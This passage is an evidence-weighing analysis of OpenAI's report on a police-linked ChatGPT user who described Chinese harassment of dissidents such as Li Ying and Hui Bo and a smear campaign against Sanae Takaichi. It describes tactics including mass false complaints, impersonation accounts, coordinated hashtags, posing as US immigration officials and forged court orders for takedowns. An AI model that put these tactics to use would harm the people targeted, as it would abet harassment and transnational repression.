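Neither account identifies a driver, and the Utah story is second-hand, so the accounts don't connect the crashes to the Chinese government or the user's unit. They show that Jie was still protesting in public nearly three years after the false obituaries.

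### Wang Dan and two others

Wang Dan was a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The user reported that China's public security services had spread false sexual claims about Wang and two other dissidents, whom OpenAI did not name, in a single smear campaign. Investigators searched for the three names together and found closely matching material on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance and other sites. The activity seems to have started around mid-2023.

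OpenAI pointed out that this material always used the same three names. That is weaker evidence than the spread across sites, because a search for all three names together leaves out pages that mention only one or two. Designers use Behance to show their portfolios, and few people with a genuine grievance against three Chinese exiles would air it there. But Spamouflage had a record of posting in unlikely places, including the cooking blogs that Thomas found.

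The evidence for a coordinated campaign is therefore strong, but the user attributed it to the public security services in general. That could mean many different police units, so even a completely truthful report would not show that the user's own colleagues took part.

### Hui Bo

Hui Bo had a verified X account with about 11,000 followers when OpenAI's investigators looked at it. According to the user, operators provoked Hui into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, which led X to restrict his account. The user also claimed that the operators had opened dozens of accounts resembling Hui's, so that people searching for him would find the fakes.

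On 29 November 2025, investigators found a restriction notice on Hui's account. A search for his name brought up accounts with his name and picture, but his real account was not among the top results. Some of the fake accounts gave an email address and phone number that were not on Hui's own profile. OpenAI thought this might be a further attempt to harass him.

The restriction fits the claim, but it is much weaker evidence than the name of the revealscum site. Evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that X had restricted one in ten outspoken Chinese dissidents for reasons unrelated to the police. Finding a restriction would then multiply the odds by at most ten (1 ÷ 0.1). If the user had noticed that X had restricted Hui and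 then claimed credit for it, the restriction would have been there either way, so finding it would not change the odds.

The phrase "pro-Japan exhibition hall" is so rare that it is much stronger evidence, at least that the user was describing that site. OpenAI also had earlier evidence about who had worked on the site's code. Only X has that kind of evidence about Hui's restriction.

A hidden account can have many explanations, as a case from a year earlier illustrates. On 27 November 2024 Li Ying, who runs one of the best-known Chinese-language accounts on X, told followers that the account seemed to have vanished from X's search suggestions. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 searched for the account's Chinese name the next day and found more than 900 impersonators but not the real account, according to its statement *China* (2024). ARTICLE 19 saw little explanation other than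 that X had given in to pressure from Beijing, and demanded that the company publish any communications.

It offered no direct evidence of such pressure, which outsiders cannot distinguish from two other possible causes. False complaints could have the same result, as the user claimed they did in Hui's case. X's automated systems could also have acted without anyone in the company or the Chinese government making a decision about Li.

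#### The Bluesky accounts

The user also claimed that the teams had opened fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, aiming to do so before the dissidents opened their own. OpenAI found five accounts impersonating Hui, all created on 5 December 2024. It also found similar but smaller batches for Li and for Cai Xia, a former professor at the party's school for senior officials.

Impersonation was a common problem on Bluesky at the time. Lincoln Daily News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots* cites a check by Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, who found in late November 2024 that 44 of the 100 most-followed named people on the site had at least one duplicate. Bluesky removed about two-thirds of the duplicates within two weeks. Indicator's *44 of the top 100 Bluesky accounts have a duplicate* notes that it wasn't always possible to tell whether the bigger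 accounts were themselves genuine.

A single impostor account would therefore be very weak evidence. But Mantzarlis studied the site's most popular users, whose names are useful to scammers and attention-seekers. A dissident with 11,000 followers on another platform is of little use to them, and five impostor accounts opened in one day suggest that someone deliberately created them as a batch. The Bluesky accounts are better evidence than the restriction on X, although they don't show who opened them either.

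Many other critics of Beijing have also been impersonated online. New Lines Magazine's *Critics of Beijing Face Increasing Impersonation Attacks* reports that the Chinese-Australian artist Badiucao discovered a string of impostors on X a few days after opening an exhibition in Warsaw that the Chinese embassy had tried to stop. The pattern makes a Chinese state campaign more plausible, but it also means the user's unit is only one possible culprit.

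### Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders

Li Ying, an artist who has lived in Italy since 2015, runs the X account "Teacher Li is not your teacher". During the November 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions, people in China sent him videos and eyewitness reports that the censors would have deleted, and he posted them on the account. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group founded by Peter Dahlin, has angered Beijing with research on how the Chinese authorities pursue people abroad, including a September 2022 report on unofficial Chinese police stations in other countries.

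OpenAI reported only that the user had described efforts to harass Li's account and attacks on Safeguard Defenders. As a match, it cited a single X account that had replied nine times in January 2025 to a post in which Li quoted a study by the group. The replies insulted both Li and the group. The same account later joined the campaign against Takaichi, which sets the replies apart from routine trolling. But the user's claim was so vague that almost any hostile post would fit it, and OpenAI's evidence shows little of what the teams did to either target, whereas the targets themselves have described much more.

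#### The group's account

Safeguard Defenders (2023) published a record of the harassment in May 2023, after keeping quiet about it since September 2022. The group had tracked one long, ungrammatical English phrase that attackers pasted into posts and videos about its police-station report. One morning in March 2023, a YouTube search for the exact phrase returned 434 videos, nine of them posted in the previous hour. Google searches on different dates returned roughly 9,000 to 38,700 results. Because search engines' totals are rough and the posts kept disappearing and reappearing, the group could only estimate that it had faced tens of thousands, or possibly hundreds of thousands, of posts and videos.

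Twitter, as X was then called, deleted about 800 accounts posing as the group in one batch and an undisclosed number in another. The group asked it to remove around 200 more, and in mid-May 2023 still counted about 100 impostors. The fake accounts copied the group's name, logo and description, and some reposted its recent messages. Twitter's automated moderation also hid material about the group for a time.

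The lookalike accounts that the user described in Hui's case were therefore an established tactic by 2022. Safeguard Defenders believed that the flood was mainly meant to make the group's real work hard to find, and that the uniform wording suggested a single organisation was in charge. It nevertheless wrote that it could not know whether a state was behind the campaign, a reasonable judgement given the evidence it had.

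#### Li's account

In a Safeguard Defenders investigation published in May 2024 and reprinted in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium*, Li described waking every morning to hundreds of replies from automated accounts. At first they insulted his parents in words, and later they used obscene drawings. He estimated in an interview for Radio Free Asia's *Exiled citizen journalist Teacher Li still a target for Beijing* (2025) that he received about 100 direct messages an hour. These are Li's own figures, and nobody has published a count of the messages.

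When Li, in a small experiment, added the name and picture of Xi Jinping, China's leader, to his posts, the attacks stopped and the accounts began to praise him. Software was most likely choosing replies based on each post's content, although human operators might also have been afraid to post insults beneath a picture of Xi. Replies chosen by software would fit a heavily automated operation better than one that relied on hundreds of people typing.

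Alongside the online abuse, Li faced pressure that only Chinese authorities could have applied. Anonymous accounts first published his personal details on 28 November 2022, and state security officers visited his parents in Anhui province the same day. Officials then came daily until mid-December and threatened to stop his parents' pensions unless he gave up his account. In April 2023 Li found that his Chinese bank and payment accounts no longer worked. His bank told him that police from various parts of China had asked for his information more than 30 times.

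These details make the user's general claim about Li very believable, but they make it harder to attribute any one attack to the user's unit. State security, the provincial police and the local police chief took part in the visits, and other police forces were asking about Li's money. An insult under one of Li's posts could have come from any of these organisations, from a company working for them or from a volunteer.

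After Li gave a former address on a passport application, a businessman turned up there looking for him. Safeguard Defenders linked the man to one of China's overseas police stations, according to the BBC's *A cartoon cat has been vexing China’s censors*. Critics accuse Beijing of using such intermediaries so that it can deny involvement. Yaqiu Wang of the American organisation Freedom House told the BBC that some nationalists help the authorities because they expect it to be good for business, which suggests they may not need orders.

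Some of the irrelevant posts around dissidents may not be political. The user claimed that teams buried critical conversations under such posts, but commercial spammers can do that too. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) compared two searches for "Beijing" in Chinese on X. The December 2022 search returned an advertisement for sports betting, and the top result in May 2024 was an advertisement for sexual services. Posts like these had drowned out news of the 2022 protests, but that doesn't show whether anyone posted them for that purpose.

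### The account @xu96175836

The user also described a campaign against @xu96175836, a pro-Taiwan account on X. The operators claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about it, send it terrorist images in private messages and file false complaints. OpenAI did not say who runs the X account.

Only the comments would be visible to the public, and OpenAI published no examples of them. The recipient could confirm the private messages, which is not true of most of the unchecked claims. If the owner of @xu96175836 still had such images, with dates and senders' names, the claim would become one of the best supported in the case, because it would be hard for the user to have known about private messages without a connection to the senders. X could confirm the complaints. OpenAI did not say whether it had asked X or the account's owner.

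### What the harassment achieved

The user's reports claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether, and that platforms had taken down some of their accounts. OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment that went with them. It found that Li, Hui and @xu96175836 were still active on X on 30 November 2025.

The second finding does not refute the first, because OpenAI did not say which dissidents had supposedly given up. Investigators would also have had more trouble finding anyone who had closed an account and stopped writing than finding three people who were still posting. "Active" is also a low standard, since Hui's account was active while a warning covered it and impostors filled the search results.

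The best evidence on lost followers comes from Li's case, where the cause was mostly offline. In the winter of 2023–24, police in China began questioning his followers. A CNN report carried by the local station KEYT describes how officers summoned one follower, whom it calls Lee, and asked about Li's account. Lee, who didn't know whether he followed it, logged into X in front of an officer, found the account and unfollowed it.

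More than 100 followers had told Li about such encounters by 25 February 2024, when he posted a warning that anyone who felt afraid should unfollow him. About 200,000 people did so within days. Insults and fake accounts had caused no known loss of that size. A status report could truthfully record the drop as a success for a campaign against Li, even if the online operators had contributed nothing to it.

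The loss was also temporary. By November 2024 Li had 1.8 million followers, and he told Radio Free Asia that the account had drawn about 6.2 billion views that year. He could still have permanently lost readers inside China, who take the greatest risk by following him and supply much of his material. Neither Li nor X has published figures that would show whether he did.

Follower counts also don't measure the harm to the people targeted. Li has moved house often since someone published his old address and phone number, and he expects never to see his parents again. His experience is common among Beijing's critics abroad. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined the cases of 105 targets of Chinese repression around the world, and half of those it and its partners interviewed said their relatives in China had been harassed too.

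## The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The user's reports about dissidents mostly described work colleagues had already done. In Takaichi's case, the user came to ChatGPT before the campaign began, so OpenAI could compare the plan with what later appeared online. Takaichi is also the only foreign politician among the targets OpenAI named.

### The plan

Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China with a large ethnic Mongolian minority. In mid-October 2025, when she had just become leader of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, the user asked ChatGPT to help design and refine a campaign to discredit her. The draft had six elements. Five of them reappeared in the status report that the user wanted ChatGPT to polish at the end of the month, but OpenAI described public posts for only three:

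| Theme | Plan in mid-October | In the status report? | Public posts OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative comments | Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi | Yes | Posts and memes mocking her |
| Immigration | Criticise her stance on immigrants; send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents | Yes | None |
| Cost of living | Use fake accounts and co-opt local internet users to create pressure online | Yes | None |
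| Far-right links | Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes | Memes alleging such links |
| US tariffs | Stir up anger about the tariffs to distract from relations with China | Yes | Memes about Japanese agriculture |
| Inner Mongolia | Spread positive comments about conditions there | No | None |

Only the last element answered the criticism that had prompted the plan. The others mostly raised issues that Japanese voters already argued about, probably because few voters would have listened to a defence of China. Lee (2026), in *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan’s Security Normalization*, cites a Pew survey in which 86 per cent of Japanese respondents had an unfavourable view of China, the highest share in 25 countries. Lee argues that Chinese operations in Japan work much better when they amplify local discontent than when they praise China. The user seems to have reasoned similarly, since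 under the plan the complaints about immigration would appear to come from foreign residents and some of the pressure over prices would come from real Japanese users.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending messages for a while. The user wanted help with the planning, and the operation itself would have posted the negative comments about Takaichi. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* incorrectly says the user also asked ChatGPT to post and spread them.

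About two weeks later the user returned with the status report, which broadly followed the structure of the draft. This shows that the two documents belong together, but it is weak evidence that the operation did much under each heading, because an office with a five-heading plan would probably report under the same five headings even if it had done little.

The report also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. It is not publicly known who they were or whether any agreed. If the operation sent the fake emails, only the politicians who received them could confirm it, and they may have had no reason to suspect the emails were fake.

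OpenAI did not explain why Inner Mongolia no longer appeared on the list. Cheerful posts about the region might have reminded Japanese readers of Takaichi's criticism, or the team may have had nothing to report on it yet.

### The hashtag

According to the status report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags. One was a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", an odd expression that presumably implied Takaichi and the far right depended on each other.

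OpenAI found the hashtag in small quantities on X, Pixiv (a Japanese art-sharing site) and Blogspot, Google's blogging service, from late October onwards. Many of the accounts were only days old. One Pixiv account made all its posts on 27 October, the same day someone created a YouTube channel that later used the hashtag. Pixiv listed four of that account's five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI's models did not appear to have made them.

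Some of the material was clumsy. A Blogspot account posted a meme that alleged a secret meeting between Takaichi and Mitsuhiro Kimura, who represents the Japanese nationalist group Issuikai, using a picture of Kimura with Takaichi pasted in. The account also posted a meme about American beef with a Japanese caption but gave the post a Chinese title, a mistake that a Japanese critic of Takaichi would be unlikely to make.

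The match between the status report and these posts is far stronger evidence than the restriction on Hui Bo's X account. If the user had invented the campaign and its hashtag, the chance that new accounts would happen to use the same peculiar phrase against the same politician in the same few weeks might be one in a thousand. If the campaign was real, the chance that investigators would still find traces of it after the platforms had removed accounts might be one in two. Finding such traces would then multiply the odds that the user was telling the truth by 500 (0.5 ÷ 0.001), compared with at most ten in the earlier example about Hui. These numbers are guesses, but it is hard to think of reasonable ones that would make coincidence a good explanation.

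It is very unlikely that the user simply saw the hashtag online and claimed credit for it. OpenAI did not give the exact day the user pasted in the status report, so some of the posts may have been public by then. But the user's October plan had proposed attacking Takaichi over both the far right and American tariffs two weeks before memes on those subjects appeared alongside the hashtag.

The user therefore almost certainly had inside knowledge of the campaign, though a contractor's employee could also have had it. OpenAI named only one hashtag from the set and did not say whether investigators had looked for the others.

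In November, investigators found accounts using a second version of the hashtag, with the same meaning but in more idiomatic Japanese. Both versions appeared on the YouTube channel, which posted the same video three times, on 27 October under the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes", on 6 November with the original hashtag and on 18 November with the new one. OpenAI inferred that the same operators had updated their slogan.

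The X account that had insulted Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders was still using the old version on 19 November, so the correction had apparently not reached everyone. That day it posted five messages with the hashtag and a sixth in the same style without it. Its only earlier activity was the nine replies to Li's post between 13 and 17 January.

Few real people would open an account to insult a Chinese dissident for five days, post nothing for ten months and then start posting about Japanese politics. This pattern suggests that the operators kept a stock of accounts and used them as new tasks came in. The account could also have passed to different operators during the gap, for instance if a company rented out the same fake accounts to different clients. If it did not, the people who attacked Li also worked on the campaign against Takaichi, as the user's reports implied.

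### Few views and many missing accounts

Almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI found. On 28 November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. The posts on X and Pixiv typically had no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Some of these views probably came from the operators.

The figures cover only the accounts still online when investigators looked. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, and outsiders can no longer see what those accounts posted or how many people saw it. The handful of posts OpenAI found is therefore a poor measure of how much the operation published.

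It is harder to say whether the missing accounts would change the assessment of the campaign's reach. Platforms may be quicker to notice accounts that post a lot or attract attention, in which case the removed accounts would have reached more people than those still online. But an account that lasts only a few days has little time to gain followers.

Data from an older case suggests that most of the missing posts also failed. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. Twitter removed them that year and gave their posts to outside researchers, including DiResta's team at Stanford University. Of 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) received no likes, but the most successful one drew 31,303 engagements. The removed accounts in the Takaichi campaign could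 have had a similarly successful post, although that would be surprising for accounts so new.

DiResta writes that this kind of cooperation collapsed within months of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which closed the day after the company released the data. If X and the other platforms kept records of the accounts they removed in October 2025, they could still resolve much of the uncertainty by checking how many accounts used the hashtags and whether anyone outside the operation saw the posts.

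### After the Taiwan remark

On 7 November 2025, Takaichi told the Japanese parliament that an attack on Taiwan could trigger a Japanese military response. China reacted strongly and mostly in public. *From hip-hop song to satirical cartoons, China-Japan row ratchets up online* (Kok, 2025) describes an animated music video in which the state broadcaster CCTV called her a "troublemaker". According to Lee, China's consul general in Osaka wrote that a "dirty neck" had to be cut off.

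The user's plan predated Takaichi's remark about Taiwan by about three weeks, so it can't have been a response to it. Accounts that used the second hashtag later criticized her Taiwan comments in English, and the account that had attacked Li accused Takaichi of threatening to start a war with China.

Investigators were fortunate to have material from October, because after 7 November Chinese state media, officials and presumably many ordinary nationalists were attacking Takaichi, and a hostile post was no longer much evidence of who was behind it. Without the hashtag, OpenAI would have found it very hard to separate the user's operation from the other attacks.

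Official channels had been growing more important before the row. Japan Nexus Intelligence and ASPI's *インド太平洋における中国の情報工作* (2026), a joint study by a Japanese analysis firm and an Australian think tank, found that Chinese state media and diplomats did more during 2025 to undermine Japan's position as a security partner in the region. These channels offered more reach and legitimacy than covert networks, at lower risk. Covert networks were still active, but they had become less reliable as researchers exposed them and platforms removed their accounts. The campaign's early account losses fit this pattern.

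#### The Yomiuri analysis

In an analysis published on 23 March 2026, the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and the Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to work out when the wave of criticism began and whether Beijing had coordinated it. Sakana AI's system used three language models to identify the narratives in 1.1 million social media posts and sort them into broader groups (Sakana AI, 2026). For example, it classed a demand that Takaichi withdraw an "erroneous" statement as a complaint about interference over Taiwan, which a search for the word "Taiwan" would have missed.

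The system then generated many hypotheses, each with supporting data, for human analysts to narrow down. Yomiuri chose the hypothesis that China had worked out a unified strategy after the remark and only then started criticising Japan on a large scale. Its reporters checked this with Japanese and Chinese government sources and outside experts.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, the analysis covered 400,000 posts critical of Japan, 320,000 from X and the rest from Weibo. The X posts were in Japanese, English and Chinese and dated from 24 October to 17 January. Few critical posts appeared in the three days after the remark. The number rose briefly on 10 November, when China's foreign ministry criticised Takaichi, fell again, and then surged on 13 and 14 November as Beijing summoned the Japanese ambassador. Weibo accounts affiliated with the Communist Party followed a similar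 pattern. Yomiuri concluded that the Chinese government had probably spent six days watching Japan's response before deciding what to do.

The pattern fits that explanation, but ordinary users also post more when a dispute is in the news, as it is when a government summons an ambassador. A count of critical posts can't show whether the people posting were following instructions or were just angry. The similar timing among party-affiliated accounts is better evidence of coordination, since the people running them have a reason to wait for a signal. The interviews also support this conclusion, although the Japanese official quoted by Asia Business Daily, who found it plausible, called Chinese decision-making a black box.

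The choice of hypothesis is another weakness. A system that produces very many hypotheses will produce some that fit the data by chance, so the one Yomiuri selected needed evidence from outside the data. The newspaper looked for such evidence, but readers of the summaries can't judge how strong it was.

The study provides very little information about the user's operation. It examined narratives and timing, not who controlled particular accounts. Sakana AI's Junya Ishii used the debate that followed the 7 November remark as the example when he presented the company's work in December 2025, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute's *AI×インテリジェンス 認知戦での活用* (2025). That debate is a poor source of evidence about a campaign that began in October. The data included late October, but even 100 posts with the hashtag would have been only 0.03 per cent of the 320,000 posts from X.

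Sinopsis' *China’s “Special Cognitive Warfare Operation” Against Japan and Its Trajectory* argues, contrary to Yomiuri, that Beijing had prepared the campaign in advance and used Takaichi's remark as a pretext. The October plan shows that someone connected to the police was already trying to discredit her, but it doesn't show that the leadership had prepared the much larger campaign that followed. OpenAI's summary of the plan mentions Inner Mongolia and not Taiwan, and the resulting posts were a tiny part of what followed. Both accounts could be partly right if officials had material ready but still needed six days to get permission to use it.

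### The election of February 2026

Takaichi's party won a landslide in the general election of 8 February 2026. Several groups of researchers found networks that had attacked her around the vote. *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes the best documented of these. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, published it one day after OpenAI's report.

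The network had more than 330 fake accounts on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube, which researchers sorted into six clusters by subject. The largest, with 151 accounts, targeted Americans. The Japanese cluster had 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels, according to Reuters. They accused Takaichi of corruption and portrayed her as a "cult-backed" leader driving Japan towards war.

FDD judged that the network was very likely Chinese. The same accounts defended Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. X's location feature placed several of them in Hong Kong or showed that they used the Chinese Android app, and the accounts were busiest during Chinese office hours. Taiwan and Singapore share those hours, so the timing alone would prove little, but together the indicators are fairly strong evidence. The tactics also resembled those of Spamouflage. China's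 embassy in Washington called the analysis groundless.

Most of the accounts got little engagement. One post accusing Takaichi of belonging to a cult received two likes but more than 1,000 views, roughly ten times as many as the most-viewed Pixiv meme from October. FDD thinks the network used its own replies and reposts to make X's algorithm show its posts to more people. In the American cluster, six accounts with fewer than ten followers each collected nearly 18,000 views this way. X's figures don't show how many of those views came from real people who noticed the posts.

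The user's organisation may also have run this network. Both operations used X, Blogspot and YouTube and called Takaichi a warmonger, and OpenAI also saw similarities between the October posts and Spamouflage. But FDD did not report the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag or any account from OpenAI's case, and the cult allegation was not one of the themes in the user's plan. The similar style could instead come from another province's team doing the same kind of work.

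Other researchers found more accounts. The newspaper Nikkei found that about 400 accounts had spread hashtags such as "Sanae Takaichi, traitor to the people", with limited impact, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. These accounts also used AI-generated images, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election* reports that Japan Nexus Intelligence counted around 3,000 X accounts that it believed to be Chinese.

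The three totals may overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. The 3,000 accounts were all created between 19 and 24 January, so they can't include any that took part in the October campaign. The same people could still have run both sets, since an operation that loses accounts so quickly has to keep opening more.

In a follow-up at the end of March, Yomiuri and Sakana AI said they suspected that China had run a similar operation during the election, with more emphasis on posts in English, according to Yahoo! News' *中国 2月の衆院選時も認知戦か* (2026). Expert comments published with the story suggested that the operation was aimed more at foreign journalists and policymakers than at Japanese voters, and that it had a limited effect on the result. The October campaign had mostly used Japanese but also added English posts after the Taiwan remark.

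Similar accusations continued to circulate. In May, the head of Japan Nexus Intelligence said that foreign disinformation was aimed at labeling Takaichi a right-winger (Taipei Times, 2026). Jun Osawa of the Nakasone Peace Institute described election memes that called her a militarist (IANS, *China expanding influence operations across Indo-Pacific*, 2026). The user's plan had included a similar attack, but it is an obvious one to make against a conservative politician who wants a stronger military, and Takaichi's opponents in Japan make it too. Researchers would need something as distinctive as the hashtag, or an account that had appeared in both campaigns, to tie any of these later posts to the user's unit.

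## Impersonated US immigration officials, forged court papers and other claims that cannot be checked

Much of the press coverage repeated two of the user's claims about the United States. Investigators could search for the hashtag against Takaichi, but they had no public trace to search for with either of these claims.

The user wrote that Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI did not name the dissident, who apparently lived in the United States. The user also quoted a Chinese security official as saying that operators had forged papers from a US county court and submitted them to an unnamed social media platform to get it to take something down. The official said that the operators had not completed the attempt but that it showed potential.

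OpenAI gave no date for either episode. It did not say whether the impostors phoned, wrote or turned up in person, whether the dissident believed them, or what the court papers ordered. The claim about the court papers is also at least third-hand, since it passed from the official to the user and then to OpenAI.

Some retellings went beyond OpenAI's account. OpenAI reported no request for ChatGPT to make the fake court papers, and the user was quoting an official about other people's work. But NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reported that the user had described creating the papers, just after stating that people linked to China had used OpenAI's tools to draft political content. Readers could easily conclude that ChatGPT had made the forgeries.

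Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Chinese Law-Enforcement-Linked ChatGPT Use Exposed Global Repression Network* listed the forged documents and the impersonation among the claims that investigators had matched to real-world activity, but they had matched neither. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* presented the forged papers as a documented tactic "to force post removals", although OpenAI did not report that the platform had removed anything. Lyngaas was more careful and called it "an effort", but added that the target was a dissident's account, which OpenAI did not specify. Taiwan News correctly reported that the operators never fully carried out the attempt.

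OpenAI's summary may have added to the confusion by listing "forging documents and impersonating US officials" among the campaign's tactics. This suggests routine practice, but the case study describes one episode of each.

Another likely source of confusion is "False Witness", the fake law firm scam that very likely ran from Cambodia. The scammers had a fake website for the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online fraud. They also used ChatGPT to forge legal credentials, including a New York State Bar Association membership card. They were after money, and OpenAI reported no connection between them and the police-linked account.

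### Posing as immigration officials

A dissident who believed the immigration officer was real might fear deportation. Non-citizens need the government's permission to stay in the United States, and a dissident deported to China could face prison. Criticising the Chinese government is not a crime in the United States, so a citizen who knew the law could ignore the warning. OpenAI did not give the dissident's immigration status.

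Real cases make such a threat more believable. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Chinese citizen journalist seeking asylum in US faces deportation* (2025) describes Guan Heng, who fled China fearing retaliation for his coverage of Uyghur detention camps. US authorities detained him in August 2025 and proposed deporting him to Uganda, but later dropped the plan. The user's colleagues may have made their threat long before Guan's case, but any exile who followed it would have taken a call from an immigration officer seriously.

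There is good evidence that people impersonate immigration officers in the United States. *FBI Warns of Criminals Posing as ICE, Urges Agents to ID Themselves*, by Cameron and Haskins, describes an FBI bulletin, unrelated to China, about criminals who used this disguise to commit robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults in several states. The bureau asked real officers to cooperate when people wanted to verify their identity, for instance by calling a local police station.

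The FBI has also warned about fake Chinese police. Its *Chinese Police Imposters Incorporate Aggressive Tactics to Target U.S.-Based Chinese Community* (2024) describes criminals who phone people in the United States, often Chinese students, and accuse them of a financial crime in China. The callers demand money and persuade victims to accept round-the-clock video and audio monitoring. An episode of the FBI's podcast explains that such a call may seem far-fetched to an American but very real to someone who knows how the Chinese government behaves.

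These impostors want money, whereas the user described a warning about public statements. If a dissident reported a fake officer who talked only about politics and never asked for money, the impostor would probably not be an ordinary fraudster.

The FBI's *Criminals Pose as Chinese Authorities to Target US-based Chinese Community* also concerns a different disguise. It advises that foreign officials conducting legitimate law enforcement in the United States must coordinate with the American authorities. That gives people a reason to distrust a stranger who claims to be a Chinese police officer, but not one who claims to be a US official.

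The closest parallel with a proven or suspected link to Beijing involves real American officers. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice charged a serving deportation officer and a retired Department of Homeland Security agent with obstructing an investigation into the leak of confidential records on Chinese dissidents. According to the indictment, the retired agent, then working as a private investigator, asked the deportation officer and a colleague to look the dissidents up in a restricted database. The results included passport photographs and flight and immigration records. The deportation officer admitted receiving a gift card in return for the searches, according to court documents. Prosecutors alleged that three other defendants used the information to harass the dissidents on behalf of the Chinese government.

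An impostor with such records could sound genuine by mentioning a dissident's visa or last flight. But the claims in the case were allegations, and they did not include anyone posing as an immigration official. OpenAI did not report that the user's colleagues had access to American records.

An approach in person is also conceivable. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Brooklyn jury in 2026 convicted Lu Jianwang of acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government in connection with a police station in lower Manhattan that Lu had helped open and run for China's Ministry of Public Security. The ministry therefore had people in the United States who could have knocked on a door, but a phone call from China would have cost less and been safer.

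Investigators have suspected Chinese hackers of impersonating American officials too. A letter published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked for a briefing on emails sent in the committee chairman's name, possibly by the Chinese hacking group APT41. The emails were apparently part of a hacking attempt. They show that someone was willing to impersonate an American official, but not that anyone did so to frighten a dissident.

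An attacker can also bring in the real authorities, rather than impersonate them, by faking a message from the target. New Lines Magazine describes how four armed police officers arrested Andrew Phelan, a commentator on China, at home in Melbourne. A Chinese-Australian reporter had received an email in Phelan's name that threatened to rape and kill her.

Together, these cases make the user's claim plausible, but they are much weaker evidence that it is true. Inventing a phone call is even easier than making one, and someone padding a status report would also choose a tactic that sounded realistic.

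### Forged court papers

An American court order against the person who wrote a post usually does not bind the platform that hosts it, but platforms often comply anyway. In *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh explains that they do so because removing a page from search results after a court has found it libellous helps the person it libelled, gives users more accurate results and respects the court. A forged order can therefore get a post removed even though no judge issued it.

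Google's *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders* explains how people can use a web form to submit a court order against someone else. They provide a copy of the order, the addresses of the pages, the offending text and the part of the order that requires removal. A forger can supply all of these, so the main obstacle is that Google seems to check most orders against court records.

Volokh found more than 90 apparently forged orders that people had sent to Google and other companies. One was a 2016 judgment from Miami-Dade County, Florida, which declared a business reporter's article libellous. The case number belonged to a different case, and the company named as the plaintiff had never sued the reporter. Google still removed the article from its search results.

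That was an exception. Volokh thinks Google recognised most of the forgeries as suspect and ignored them. But one persistent forger often succeeded. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Businessman Pleads Guilty To Conspiracy To Forge A Federal Judge's Signature* describes how Michael Arnstein sent Google more than ten counterfeit federal court orders between 2014 and 2017 against websites that criticised his business. In a county court case described in Berkman Klein Center's *Hotelier and lawyers try using allegedly false court order to stop news* (2019), prosecutors charged a hotel executive with counterfeiting the court's seal after someone sent an order to Google.

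Accounts differ slightly on how common the problem was. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* reports that nearly 200 of 700 orders (29 per cent) were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious. Volokh's account counts more than 200 suspect orders in addition to about 700 seemingly legitimate ones, which would make the share about 22 per cent (200 ÷ 900). By either count, the practice was common enough that the security official's idea was not new.

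A county court is a sensible choice for a forger because the United States has more than 3,000 counties, and an employee at a social media company is unlikely to know what each court's orders look like. But many courts put their records online, so a careful employee could discover the forgery in minutes.

Such a check may explain why the operators did not finish, since the platform could have asked for a case number or further proof. The operators could also have lost interest. If they presented the documents, as the official said, somebody at the platform probably received them.

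The official's optimism is understandable, because although Arnstein faced up to five years in prison, American prosecutors would struggle to arrest a forger in China. Some fraudulent claims would also pass a check of the court records. Volokh found about 30 cases in which someone appeared to have filed a real lawsuit against an invented defendant, who then "admitted" the libel. The court issued a genuine order, and Google had no easy way to tell that the defendant did not exist.

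Operators can also get content removed without forging court papers. According to OCCRP's *'I terminated this channel'* (2026), people in an underground market charge up to $5,000 to remove news reports from social media by filing fake copyright claims. YouTube took down the channel of Monitori, an independent outlet in Georgia, after copyright claims against three videos. Sending a false copyright claim is much easier than forging a judge's order, and it resembles the abusive reporting that the user's teams already practised. The user once suggested that some of their false complaints had included AI-generated "screenshots", though OpenAI did not say which model had made them.

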